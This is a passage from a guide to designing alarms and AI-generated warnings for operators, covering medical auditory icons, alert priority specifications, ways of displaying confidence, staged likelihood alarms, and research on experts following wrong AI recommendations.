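Operators may also need to hear where a sound comes from. The air traffic handbook recommends sounds from 500 to 3,000 Hz because people can easily locate them, but it also cites research in which sounds around 2,000 Hz were the hardest to locate. Designers can avoid choosing a single frequency by using sounds that combine many.

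### Medical sounds that resemble the problem

Earlier versions of the medical alarm standard gave each type of problem a short melody. The melodies shared the same rhythm and similar tones, and clinicians found them hard to learn. In 2020, the IEC added auditory icons, which are sounds that resemble the problem:

| Condition | Sound |
|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | Heartbeat |
| Artificial perfusion (pumping blood by machine) | Churning, bubbling water |
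| Ventilation | Breathing in, then out |
| Oxygen | Irregular dripping |
| Temperature or energy delivery | Whistling kettle |
| Drug or fluid delivery | Shaken pill bottle |
| Equipment or supply failure | Motor that starts and stops abruptly |

An "auditory pointer" accompanies the icon to attract attention, indicate the priority and help staff find the device. Manufacturers may still use the old melodies, although the 2020 amendment says the new sounds are intended to become compulsory in a later version.

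*Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) compared three of the icons with three tonal alarms based on the old standard. The 83 volunteers had to identify each alarm while watching a stream of letters for repeats. The groups with icons correctly identified an average of 10.5 or 10.9 alarms, depending on how they had learned the sounds, compared with 9.5 or 9.7 for the groups with tones. The first of the three scenarios contained 12 alarms. People also responded faster to icons, in about 2.9 seconds rather than 3.6, and did about as well on the letter task with either type of alarm.

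The volunteers were mostly students, with an average age of 20, working online with three sounds, so the size of the benefit on a noisy ward is uncertain. The tones were also very similar, and two differed only in their last two notes, which made them harder to tell apart than a well-designed set would be. Edworthy led the research that produced the new sounds, but the case for icons over the old melodies is still strong. The result agrees with earlier studies that Edworthy and colleagues cite, and they also report that people recognise the icons with 80% accuracy after hearing them once.

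It is less clear how to use auditory icons for predictions. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe a driving simulation by Graham in which drivers reacted faster to these sounds than to conventional warnings, but also braked more often when no collision was imminent. A heartbeat sound for a predicted cardiac arrest could similarly make a nurse rush to a patient whose heart is still beating normally. The pointer should therefore match the deadline for action, and the text should include "predicted". Sepsis and unexplained anomalies have no obvious icon, and neither does the standard's general category, so those warnings would use the pointer alone.

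### When speech or vibration helps

Speech is most useful when the operator must act immediately and may be looking elsewhere. The FAA recommends it for time-critical warnings because it identifies the condition without making the crew look at a display. In airport towers, one alarm tells controllers to order a "Go around!", meaning the pilot should abandon the landing. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite research in other fields in which adding speech to high-priority alarms shortened response times.

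Speech takes longer than a tone, can interfere with radio calls and excludes people who don't understand the language. Edworthy and colleagues report that speech and spearcons, which are sped-up spoken words, can outperform auditory icons. The committees that updated the medical standard still decided against speech because they didn't want to impose one language worldwide and were concerned that patients and visitors would understand the alarms. A relative at the bedside should not hear "cardiac arrest predicted" from a machine, particularly if the prediction may be false.

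The FAA advises using the same words in speech and on the screen where practical, and using a voice that does not sound panicked. The spoken part of an AI warning can usually leave out the confidence score. "Steam header two low, predicted" takes about three seconds to say, and a percentage would lengthen the message when the operator most needs to start acting.

Vibration suits people who move around or work in noise. *Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* describes prototypes by Cobus and Heuten that alert intensive care nurses through lights, vibration or bone-conducted sound, without adding to the noise on the ward. According to the air traffic handbook, people can distinguish vibration rhythms more easily than strengths, so faster pulses signal urgency better than stronger ones. An unexpected vibration can startle the wearer, and air traffic control has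 not yet used vibration, so a team should test it during normal work before relying on it.

### A specification for one warning at three priorities

The table applies these choices to a steam pressure forecast at an invented plant. It is 14:00, and operators need four minutes to shed equipment before a dip. They check the steam screen once an hour, so even the low-priority warning needs a sound. Confidence is the same in all three columns because priority depends on the deadline.

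The plant uses three of the air traffic handbook's shapes and adds exclamation marks. Its flash rates meet the control-room style guide, and its sound patterns for high and medium priority come from the patient monitor. A hospital would need the slower flash rates used on medical equipment, and an aeroplane manufacturer would have to check every entry against the FAA rule.

| Feature | High priority | Medium priority | Low priority |
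|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dip | 14:06 | 14:14 | 14:49 |
| Latest time to start shedding equipment | 14:02 | 14:10 | 14:45 |
| Colour and symbol | Red square, !!! | Yellow triangle, !! | Cyan diamond, ! |
| Flashing before acknowledgement | Symbol only, 4 Hz | Symbol only, 1 Hz | None |
| Position | Alarm list and a banner on the main screen | Alarm list | Alarm list |
| Text | STEAM HEADER 2 LOW: PREDICTED 14:06 | STEAM HEADER 2 LOW: PREDICTED 14:14 | STEAM HEADER 2 LOW: PREDICTED 14:49 |
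| Mark of origin | "PREDICTED" and a dashed outline | Same | Same |
| Confidence | "72%" in grey text | Same | Same |
| Sound | Ten fast pulses every 10 seconds | Three slower pulses every 25 seconds | One short tone, once |
| Speech | "Steam header two low, predicted", between bursts of pulses | None | None |
| Vibration for an operator away from the desk | Fast pulses | Slow pulses | None |
| After acknowledgement | Sound, vibration and flashing stop; symbol stays red | Sound, vibration and flashing stop; symbol stays yellow | Symbol stays cyan |
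| If pressure actually falls | "PREDICTED" and the dashed outline disappear; the conventional alarm sounds | Same | Same |

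## Showing confidence to the operator

The steam warning above has "72%" beside it in grey text, but a percentage is only one way to show how likely a warning is to be true. A team should first ask whether the operator would act differently at 30% than at 90%. If toxic gas may reach two technicians within a minute, the operator should call them in either case, so a number only gives the operator more to read. A nurse with 57 alerts and time for 24 would use the likelihood to choose which patients to see.

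### Six formats for one alert

The table shows how an alert from the invented hospital ward might look in each format. At the higher of the ward's two thresholds, 38% of alerts are true.

| Format | Text on the screen | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | Bed 12: deterioration predicted | All alerts look equally likely |
| Named stage | Bed 12: deterioration predicted, higher likelihood | Staff have to learn how often "higher" is right |
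| Percentage | Bed 12: deterioration predicted, 38% | Does not explain what the 38% is a share of |
| Frequency | Bed 12: deterioration predicted; 4 of 10 such alerts are true | Takes longer to read |
| Trend | Bed 12: deterioration predicted, 38%, up from 15% at 13:00 | Random variation can look like news |
| Record on similar cases | Bed 12: deterioration predicted; 3 of 20 past alerts for heart-failure patients were true | Needs enough similar cases with known outcomes |

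A designer can combine these, for example a named stage with a frequency. All except the first mislead if nobody has compared the model's scores with outcomes. A stage's name can also mislead. For example, "probable" would be wrong for the alert in the table, because most such alerts are false.

The last row gives a much lower figure than the others because it concerns a narrower group of patients. This figure is more relevant to a patient with heart failure, but less certain. With three true alerts out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share of alerts that are true runs from about 5% to 36%.

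### What a second alert stage adds on the ward

The ward's lower threshold produces 57 alerts a day, of which 14% are true. A likelihood alarm system can keep that threshold and use the higher one to divide the alerts. About 16 go into a high stage, where 38% are true, and about 41 into a low stage, where 5% are true. Researchers call this a three-stage system because they count silence as a stage.

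The next table assumes, as before, that nurses have time for 24 assessments a day and cannot distinguish between alerts in the same stage.

| Display | Alerts the nurses answer | Deteriorating patients they find |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert, lower threshold | 24 of 57, at random | 3.4 |
| One kind of alert, higher threshold | All 16 | 6 |
| High and low stages | All 16 high, then 8 of 41 low | 6.4 |

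Staging finds nearly twice as many patients as the lower threshold alone. But the higher threshold alone does almost as well and leaves two hours of nursing time free. The advantage of staging is that nurses can adapt to their workload, which a fixed threshold doesn't allow. On a day when they have time for all 57 assessments they can find eight patients, and on a day when they have time for only 16 they can still find six.

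Showing a percentage on each alert could work even better, because the low stage includes patients at 2% and at 12%, and nurses could start with those at 12%. This helps only if the model ranks patients well within that stage.

### Experiments with three, four and five stages

In a 1988 study by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, participants did a tracking task while judging from a display of four numbers whether a signal was present. A simulated monitoring system showed them how likely a signal was. This likelihood display could improve how people divided their attention, and it did not necessarily add to their mental load. The study had only four participants, so its results are a reason to test likelihood displays further rather than strong evidence that they work.

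*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports a larger test with 60 people. Participants worked in the simulated chemical plant from the research on false alarms, calculating orders while an alarm system inspected containers. Half had an ordinary red alarm. The other half had a system with the same lower threshold that divided its alerts into red alarms ("too high") and amber warnings ("possibly too high"). In each half, some people could open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

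| | Ordinary system: alarm | Three-stage system: alarm | Three-stage system: warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per 100 containers | 68 | 16 | 52 |
| Share that were true | 43% | 88% | 29% |
| Acted on, no picture available | About 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Acted on without opening the picture | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked with the picture | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When people had no picture to check alarms against, those with a three-stage alarm made fewer wrong decisions than those with an ordinary alarm. With the picture, both groups made equally few, but people with the ordinary alarm checked nearly everything. The three-stage group saved time by acting directly on most red alarms. It also completed more orders, with or without the picture.

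In the experiment with 44 students mentioned earlier, Wiczorek and colleagues added a fourth stage. They divided the warnings into 18 amber ones, 50% of which were true, and 34 yellow ones, 18% of which were true. Participants could not check whether the alarms and warnings were true. The average participant acted on all 16 alarms and 12 of the amber warnings, but on only one of the yellow ones. Participants made fewer wrong decisions with four stages than with three, and fewer with three than with two.

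However, the number of misses did not change significantly, and the response counts may explain why. Someone who acts on 38 of 68 identical alarms will find about 16 of the 29 true ones by chance and make 22 needless repairs. Participants with three stages acted on 28 alerts, which would include 17 or 18 true ones, and those with four stages acted on 29, which would include about 20. The stages mostly reduced needless repairs, from 22 to about ten. That is useful in a factory, but less useful where the main fear is missing a danger.

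Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better*, compared three, four and five stages with 48 participants. Participants decided correctly more often with four or five stages than with three, but five was not significantly better than four, and the researchers recommend four.

The fourth stage may have helped because people treated yellow warnings as silence and amber ones as alarms, in effect using an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* with 60 students, who again had no way to check alerts. The experiment compared the ordinary alarm, the three-stage system, the four-stage system, and a second ordinary alarm set at the four-stage system's middle threshold, so that 69% of its alarms were true.

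People performed best with the higher-threshold alarm. Although it missed more faulty containers than the other alarms did, its users missed fewer than any other group because they acted on practically every alarm. The four-stage system came second. It was significantly better than the ordinary low-threshold alarm at helping people tell faulty containers from good ones, but the three-stage system was not. Of the 14 people who used the four-stage system, ten ignored most of the lowest warnings and half acted on nearly all of the middle ones.

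Zirk and colleagues doubt that many designers will accept an alarm that misses more dangers, because they may be held responsible for the misses. They suggest four stages as a compromise. They make an exception for medicine, where many conditions develop gradually and a higher threshold may delay an alert without preventing it. Because the experiment deducted two points for either a miss or a needless repair, ignoring the yellow warnings was correct. A hospital that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alert can't assume that the same threshold would be best.

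### The objection that people ignore the low stage

If operators learn that low-stage alerts are usually false, they will stop answering them, including the true ones. On the ward, two deteriorating patients a day are in the low stage. The objection is serious because the experiments confirm that people do stop answering such alerts.

People also ignore true alerts when all alerts look the same. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) measured this in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, using stages much like the ward's. Thirty students did a tracking task and managed fuel while responding to engine alarms. In one half-hour session, 100 identical alarms sounded, 18 of them true. In the other, the system divided the 100 into 16 high-likelihood alarms (88% true) and 84 low-likelihood ones (5% true).

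| | Identical alarms | Two levels of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms answered | 54% | 37% |
| True alarms answered | 56%, about 10 of 18 | 80%, about 14 of 18 |
| False alarms answered | 54%, about 44 of 82 | 27%, about 22 of 82 |

When alarms were shown with their likelihood of being true, people answered fewer alarms in total but more of the true ones, and the difference was greatest when they were busiest. They ignored about four true alarms instead of about eight, even though four true alarms were marked as low likelihood.

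Ignoring the low level can also be the right decision. Under this experiment's points system, checking an alarm and handling it correctly was worthwhile only when the alarm was more than about 14% likely to be true, so the 5% alarms were not worth the interruption. The identical alarms were each 18% likely to be true and therefore all worth checking, yet people answered only about half. On the ward, the decision is much closer because the average risk in the low stage is almost exactly the risk at which checking becomes worthwhile.

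Neither reply helps the two patients. The hospital has to give the low stage a response that nurses have time for. Adding the patient to a specialist nurse's worklist would be enough, with a new alert if the patient's score crosses the higher threshold. If nobody has time even for that, the hospital should remove the low stage, because it produces 41 interruptions a day without helping patients.

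### Which figure to disclose

Different percentages can accurately describe the same alarm system. At its lower threshold, the ward's model classifies 90% of all patients correctly, but only 14% of its alerts are true. A nurse who sees "90% accurate" beside an alert could easily think the patient has a 90% chance of being in danger.

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared such figures with 60 people. Participants kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick while a detector looked for people in photographs from drones. They could not see both displays at once, so every look at the photographs took time from the joystick task. Each participant used a less reliable and a more reliable detector. Three groups received different figures, each with instruction in what it meant and how to calculate it. These are the results for the less reliable detector:

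| Figures disclosed | Values | Silences trusted without a look | Score per trial, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 54% of alerts correct, 92% of silences correct | 84% | 11.0 |
| Overall success | 74% of all judgements correct | 47% | 10.6 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% of threats detected, 69% of harmless sets passed | 38% | 9.9 |

Across both detectors, the group given hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than the other two groups, which did not clearly differ. Those rates are the sensitivity and specificity that suppliers often quote. Participants could not work out the PPV from them because Du and colleagues did not provide the base rate.

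Better figures helped mainly in the joystick task, because people looked at the photographs less often when the detector was silent. The figures did not improve threat detection or the rate at which people acted on alerts without checking. Du and colleagues call a reliance rate near 92% optimal because 92% of silences were correct. But someone who checks a random 8% of silences will rarely pick the ones that missed a threat, so matching the percentage is a poor standard. The result supports showing operators the percentage of alerts that are true and the percentage of silences that are correct, mainly to save them unnecessary checks.

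An overall accuracy figure does little to help an operator judge a particular case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the experimenters told participants that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, although always copying the AI would have made them right about 76% of the time. The more confident they had been beforehand, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting answer. The reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

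In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 participants make 40 predictions about people's incomes. The AI in the experiment was right 80% of the time. The researchers compared five conditions: no AI, the AI's prediction alone, and the prediction with the AI's overall accuracy, with a confidence score, or with information about how well the AI did on similar cases. They produced the information about similar cases by training a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes, so that it could identify the kinds of case in which the AI tended to be wrong.

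*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, draws lessons for doctors. It reports that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, whereas information about similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. But a reader's published notes, *Behzad et al. 2025*, say that any information about performance helped somewhat, and that confidence scores and similar-case information stood out. Both accounts rank overall accuracy lowest. Neither shows that doctors would benefit in the same way, because the participants were predicting incomes.

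A record of how often alerts were true in similar past cases can show errors that a confidence score misses. A model that has never learned how heart failure affects a patient's readings may give a confident score for every such patient, but a record of only three true alerts in 20 would reveal the mistake. The designer has to decide which cases count as similar, though, and a system that searches many groupings will find some with a bad record by chance.

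Records of past performance can also do harm. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow correct suggestions and reject wrong ones, but visualising its past performance seemed to make them rely on it more even when it was wrong. A general track record may increase trust in every suggestion, while a record limited to similar cases can lower trust where the AI is weak. That would explain why the results differ, but no experiment here compared the two kinds of record directly.

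How sure people feel is a poor test of any of these displays, because an operator who feels sure after reading "95%" may only be reflecting the number on the display. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found, in an experiment with about 200 people, that high stated certainty from the AI raised their confidence in their own decisions more than correct advice did. Both effects were small, a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale.

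### Figures that change during the event

The most realistic test of showing operators a system's changing confidence is McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability. The others had a display of its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

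The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the system's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. The reversals suggest why a trend can be worth the display space. Falling confidence gives the operator a reason to reconsider an action already under way, whereas an overall reliability figure stays the same. However, the experiment compared the whole display with a fixed figure, so it doesn't show whether the history helped or whether the current value alone would have been enough.

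Numbers can also work when they are updated repeatedly, at least for simple decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022) gave 489 students forecasts for 40 simulated storms, with seven updates for each. The students decided whether and when to take shelter from a tornado. Different groups saw the US categories "watch" and "warning", colours showing likelihood, or a percentage chance, given as either one number or a range such as 10–20%.

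Students lost 303 points for taking shelter at the first update and 1,500 for being hit without shelter, so sheltering at that point was the better choice when the chance of a hit was above about 20%. They could compare "30%" with that threshold, but "watch" didn't give them enough information to do so. The groups shown percentages had the highest understanding, trust and decision quality. *Effect of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Decision Making*, a thesis on the same research, reports that people shown "watch" and "warning" made the cautious choice most often, so judging the displays only by the number of cautious choices would have favored the worse one.

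Colours led to the greatest overestimates of likelihood, and people confused the likelihood they showed with the tornado's severity. This is another reason to reserve colour for priority, as the alerting rules require. However, Gulacsik and colleagues cite a wildfire study in which showing likelihood with colours led to better decisions under time pressure, while simple text worked better when there was no time pressure. An operator with no time to read may likewise need a coarse signal of likelihood that is visible at a glance, such as a dashed outline.

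No experiment described here tested frequencies such as "4 of 10" on an alarm display. Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reasoned more accurately with frequencies than with percentages, and suggest comparing the two. The wording "4 of 10 such alerts are true" also makes clear what the number refers to. If a display has two stages, both should use the same total, such as 8 of 20 and 1 of 20, so that operators can compare them without calculating.

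### Why the experiments disagree

Some good experiments found that staged alerts did not help, or even did harm. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, the study of student pilots that supported accepting some false alerts, also compared two alert levels with one. The extra level did not help in either of its two experiments, which had 12 pilots each. In the first, tracking errors were about 7% higher with the extra level, mainly when the alerts were visual. In the second, the extra level made pilots worse at distinguishing conflicts from harmless traffic when tracking was difficult. Bustamante and Bliss, by contrast, found that stages helped most when people were busiest.

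The difference probably comes from what the stages allowed people to do. Alerts at Bustamante and Bliss's two levels were true 88% and 5% of the time, so people needed to respond to one and could usually leave the other until later. In the pilots' display, the middle level covered aircraft that would pass at three or four miles, when the limit for a conflict was three, and about half of these alerts were real conflicts. A middle-level alert therefore gave the pilot no advice on the hardest cases. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a likelihood alarm at all, since it sorted aircraft by predicted distance. The lesson for designers is to place the dividing threshold so that each stage has its own response, because a stage whose likelihood is close to the break-even point gives the operator little help in deciding.

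The benefit of stages also depends on whether people can check the raw data. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, stages improved decisions when people could not check alerts, but only saved time when a quick and conclusive check was available. That saving may not grow as checks become slower. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) found no benefit over an ordinary alarm when checking was made more burdensome. It is therefore unclear how much time stages save on a ward, where a check takes 15 minutes.

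Raw data can also compete with the alarm for attention when time is short. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) gave 18 graduate students nine seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for knives, guns and other forbidden items. An automated aid displayed either one of two messages, "Danger" or "Safe", or one of four, which included "Warning" and "Possible safe". The students performed similarly with both displays when the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time, but significantly worse with four messages when it was right 90% of the time.

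Zhou measured performance with d′, which is higher when someone is better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. The aid alone would have scored 2.56. People using the four messages scored 1.87, roughly what Zhou estimates they could manage with no aid. The messages that expressed doubt may have led them to overrule an aid that was better at the task than they were. Zhou tested only six people at each level of reliability, so the result is a reason to test for this problem but doesn't show that it is common.

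Other results conflict because the figures shown to operators measured different things. Du and colleagues' review found that showing predictive values generally had positive results, but that an earlier experiment that disclosed a hit rate found no benefit. One exception to this pattern is a sonar experiment in which rings showing the likelihood of a target did not make people better at telling targets from noise.

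Finally, the laboratory displays used cues that suggest urgency as well as likelihood. Bustamante and Bliss marked likely alarms with red, the word "DANGER" and a 2,500 Hz tone, and unlikely ones with yellow, "WARNING" and a 500 Hz tone. The chemical plant simulation used red and amber. Bustamante and Bliss cite research in which the share of true alarms influenced people far more than urgency cues did. But a designer who follows aviation or medical rules has to show the stages with words and outlines instead, and the benefit may be smaller when people have to read.

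Participants also received training that operators rarely get. In the chemical plant experiments, they practised on 60 or 100 containers and heard a sound after each wrong decision. In the later experiments, they were then told how often each kind of alert was correct. Operators who see five AI warnings a year can't learn from experience what "higher likelihood" means, so the plant has to show the frequency on the screen or rehearse the stages in a simulator.

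### Choosing a format by the time available

The table gives a starting point. The time in it is how long the operator has to decide, after subtracting the time the action takes. Evidence from real control rooms is scarce, so a team should test its choice with its own operators.

| Time to decide | Show with the alert | Leave off the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The condition and the action; at most two stages | Percentages, trends and past cases |
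| Minutes | Two stages, each with a frequency; the evidence one click away | Long records of past cases |
| Hours or days | A percentage or range, its trend and the record on similar cases | Nothing, if the display stays readable |

When operators have only seconds to respond, the best choice is usually a single kind of alert, with a threshold high enough that they should always act on it. This matches Zirk and colleagues' result, in which people had six seconds per container. If misses are too serious to allow a high threshold, the team can lower it and make the response quick and harmless, as with the radio call to the two technicians. Two alert stages make sense only if each has a different procedure, for example "leave now" and "look at the detector". Operators can learn in training, when they have time to think about it, how often the alerts are true.

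Likelihood is most useful when operators have minutes to respond, because they can choose between alerts and perhaps check one or two. The ward's high-stage alert could read "8 of 20 such alerts are true", with the patient's recent readings one click away. The steam forecast could replace "72%" with "7 of 10 such forecasts come true", provided the plant's own records support that figure. If the likelihood changes a lot while the operator is acting, the display should show it, as the icing display did, because the change may be a reason to stop. Small changes should appear without a new signal.

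When the operator has hours or days to decide, a percentage is more useful than a stage, because a maintenance planner can weigh a probability against the cost of a repair. If the model has seen few failures, a range such as 20–40% reflects the uncertainty better than a single 30%, and the students in the tornado experiment coped with ranges. The model's record on similar cases is also worth showing, since the planner has time to check whether those cases resemble this one.

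One warning can move through all three situations. A bearing forecast might first appear on the planner's worklist with "30%, up from 10% last week" and the history of similar pumps. When the shortest time to failure drops to 40 minutes, the operator needs to see "Start pump B" and "7 of 10 such warnings are true". If the bearing begins to seize and the operator has seconds left, the display should show only the instruction.

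## Adding a recommendation and a reason to the warning

An instruction such as "Start pump B" takes about a second to read, but it gives the operator no way to notice a mistake. If a loose sensor on pump A caused the warning, the operator would take a healthy pump out of service without knowing why. Designers can add the evidence and reasoning, but operators need time to read them, and some explanations make people more likely to follow bad advice.

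### Four kinds of content

A warning can include the problem, a recommended action, the evidence and a reason. The table shows these separately for the invented plant's medium-priority steam forecast, which appears at 14:00 and predicts a dip at 14:14. The reading times assume four words a second and exclude time to understand or check the words.

| Content | Example | Reading time | Where it belongs |
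|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Steam header 2 low: predicted 14:14 | 2 seconds | First screen, always |
| What to do | Shed group C by 14:10 | 1 second | First screen, if the plant has a tested procedure |
| What the evidence is | Boiler 1 output down 18% since 13:50; header pressure still normal | 3 seconds | One fact on the first screen, the trends behind a click |
| Why | Low boiler output raised the score most; shedding group C frees enough steam to keep the compressor running | 5 seconds, or a minute for a full account | Behind a click, or in a later review |

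Evidence should take priority over a reason on the first screen because the operator can check evidence. For example, if the evidence is a fall in boiler output, the operator can look for it on the boiler's own display. A reason connects the facts to a conclusion, and during an alarm the operator can do little more than judge whether it sounds plausible.

A reason can explain either why an action is recommended or how the model arrived at its score. Operators who have practised the procedure already know why they would shed group C and not group A. The explanation of the score matters more to the engineer who later investigates a false forecast. That engineer needs the inputs, the score and the operator's actions in the order they occurred, so the system has to record them as they happen. EASA's objective EXP-09 calls for this kind of record.

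### Status displays and command displays

A status display shows the condition and leaves the response to the operator, while a command display shows which response to make. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared the two with 27 pilots flying in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing a recommended response. The location matters because ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, and pilots normally push the nose down to recover from a wing stall but pull back to recover from a tailplane stall.

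Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give further details of the experiment. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. The aid was right 70% of the time. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

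These percentages combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful when presented as a command. If an aid with these stall rates were right 70% of the time, pilots would stall in 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 = 39% of cases, more than with no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid. This estimate is rough because each group had only nine pilots, but a team can do the same calculation with results from its own simulator.

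Bragg and colleagues recommend a command display when the pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even though the command will sometimes be wrong. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would be very harmful or when the pilot has more time.

Collision avoidance is the clearest case for commands. When two airliners are less than a minute from a possible collision, the system on each flight deck can order its crew to climb or descend, and the two systems coordinate to give opposite orders. Crews should begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds and follow the order even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend while its system was ordering a climb. The other crew was also descending, as its own system had ordered, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

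A reason would not have helped those crews, because they had no time to weigh it. They could rely on the command because engineers test the logic behind it on very large numbers of simulated encounters, and the logic chooses among a small set of vertical manoeuvres. The tower alarm that tells controllers to order a "Go around!" has the further advantage that a false command does little harm compared with a collision on the runway. Abandoning a landing is routine and usually takes a few extra minutes and some fuel.

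Few AI recommendations have either advantage. A command works for the steam forecast if briefly shedding group C is harmless, but it would be a poor choice for a treatment with serious risks, such as the intravenous fluids the emergency nurse in Nevada refused to give.

### How often experts follow wrong advice

The largest effects come from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

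| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, and right advice may have raised the scores in the middle column, so they do not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice.

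A doctor can also make the same mistake as the AI without having seen its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 56% of cases if they could see it and in 39% if they could not.

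In more than a third of the unassisted consultations where the suggestion was wrong, doctors therefore appeared to follow it without having seen it. The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant, so the study suggests automation bias but does not establish it. The assistant was useful overall, since the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of assisted consultations and 62% of unassisted ones. Assisted consultations took 11% longer. One of the three researchers lists an affiliation with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

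To measure automation bias more directly, a team can record the operator's judgement before showing the advice, then count how often the operator switches from a right answer to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes this method. It also reports that people relied on automation more under time pressure in some studies and less in others. A team therefore cannot assume either effect in its own control room.

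Experts working on familiar tasks seem to be less vulnerable to automation bias than the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies of AI explanations that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work.

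Operators may also accept a wrong recommendation because rejecting it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If an operator can accept a recommendation with one key but has to fill in a form to reject it, the interface encourages acceptance. Requiring human oversight will not catch many errors if overruling the system is hard work, so rejecting should take one key too, and the system can ask for the reason after the event.

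### Common remedies and the time they take

**Showing the evidence first** gives operators a chance to reach their own conclusion, and works best when checking is easy. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. In the chemical plant experiments, people with a quick and conclusive picture made the right decision after nearly every alarm, even when most alarms were false. An alarm can show the evidence on the same screen as the advice. This adds about three seconds for one fact, whereas withholding the advice until the operator has opened a trend could add much more.

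**Asking for the operator's judgement first** also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but it can make people ignore good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions clearly helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but made little difference to those who had.

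Asking operators to make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's is usually too slow for an alarm. Suppose an operator needs three minutes to diagnose the steam system unaided. That is possible in the medium-priority case, where shedding has to begin in ten minutes, but not in the high-priority case, where it has to begin in two. The alert also reveals part of the AI's answer, since an operator who reads "steam low: predicted" can no longer judge independently whether steam will run low. The method suits a maintenance planner with days to decide, or a doctor who reads a scan before the AI's result appears.

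**Offering several options** seems to have made radiologists more likely to fix on one in an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, although it is meant to prevent this. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases with the list, compared with 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis. The cases GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats, which may explain some of this gap.

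Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. The lists averaged 209 words and took 52 seconds to read, nearly half the time available in the high-priority steam case, so a long list is unsuitable for an urgent alarm. If two responses are plausible, the display can show what to check to choose between them, such as "Boiler 1 output low: shed group C. Output normal: check the sensor."

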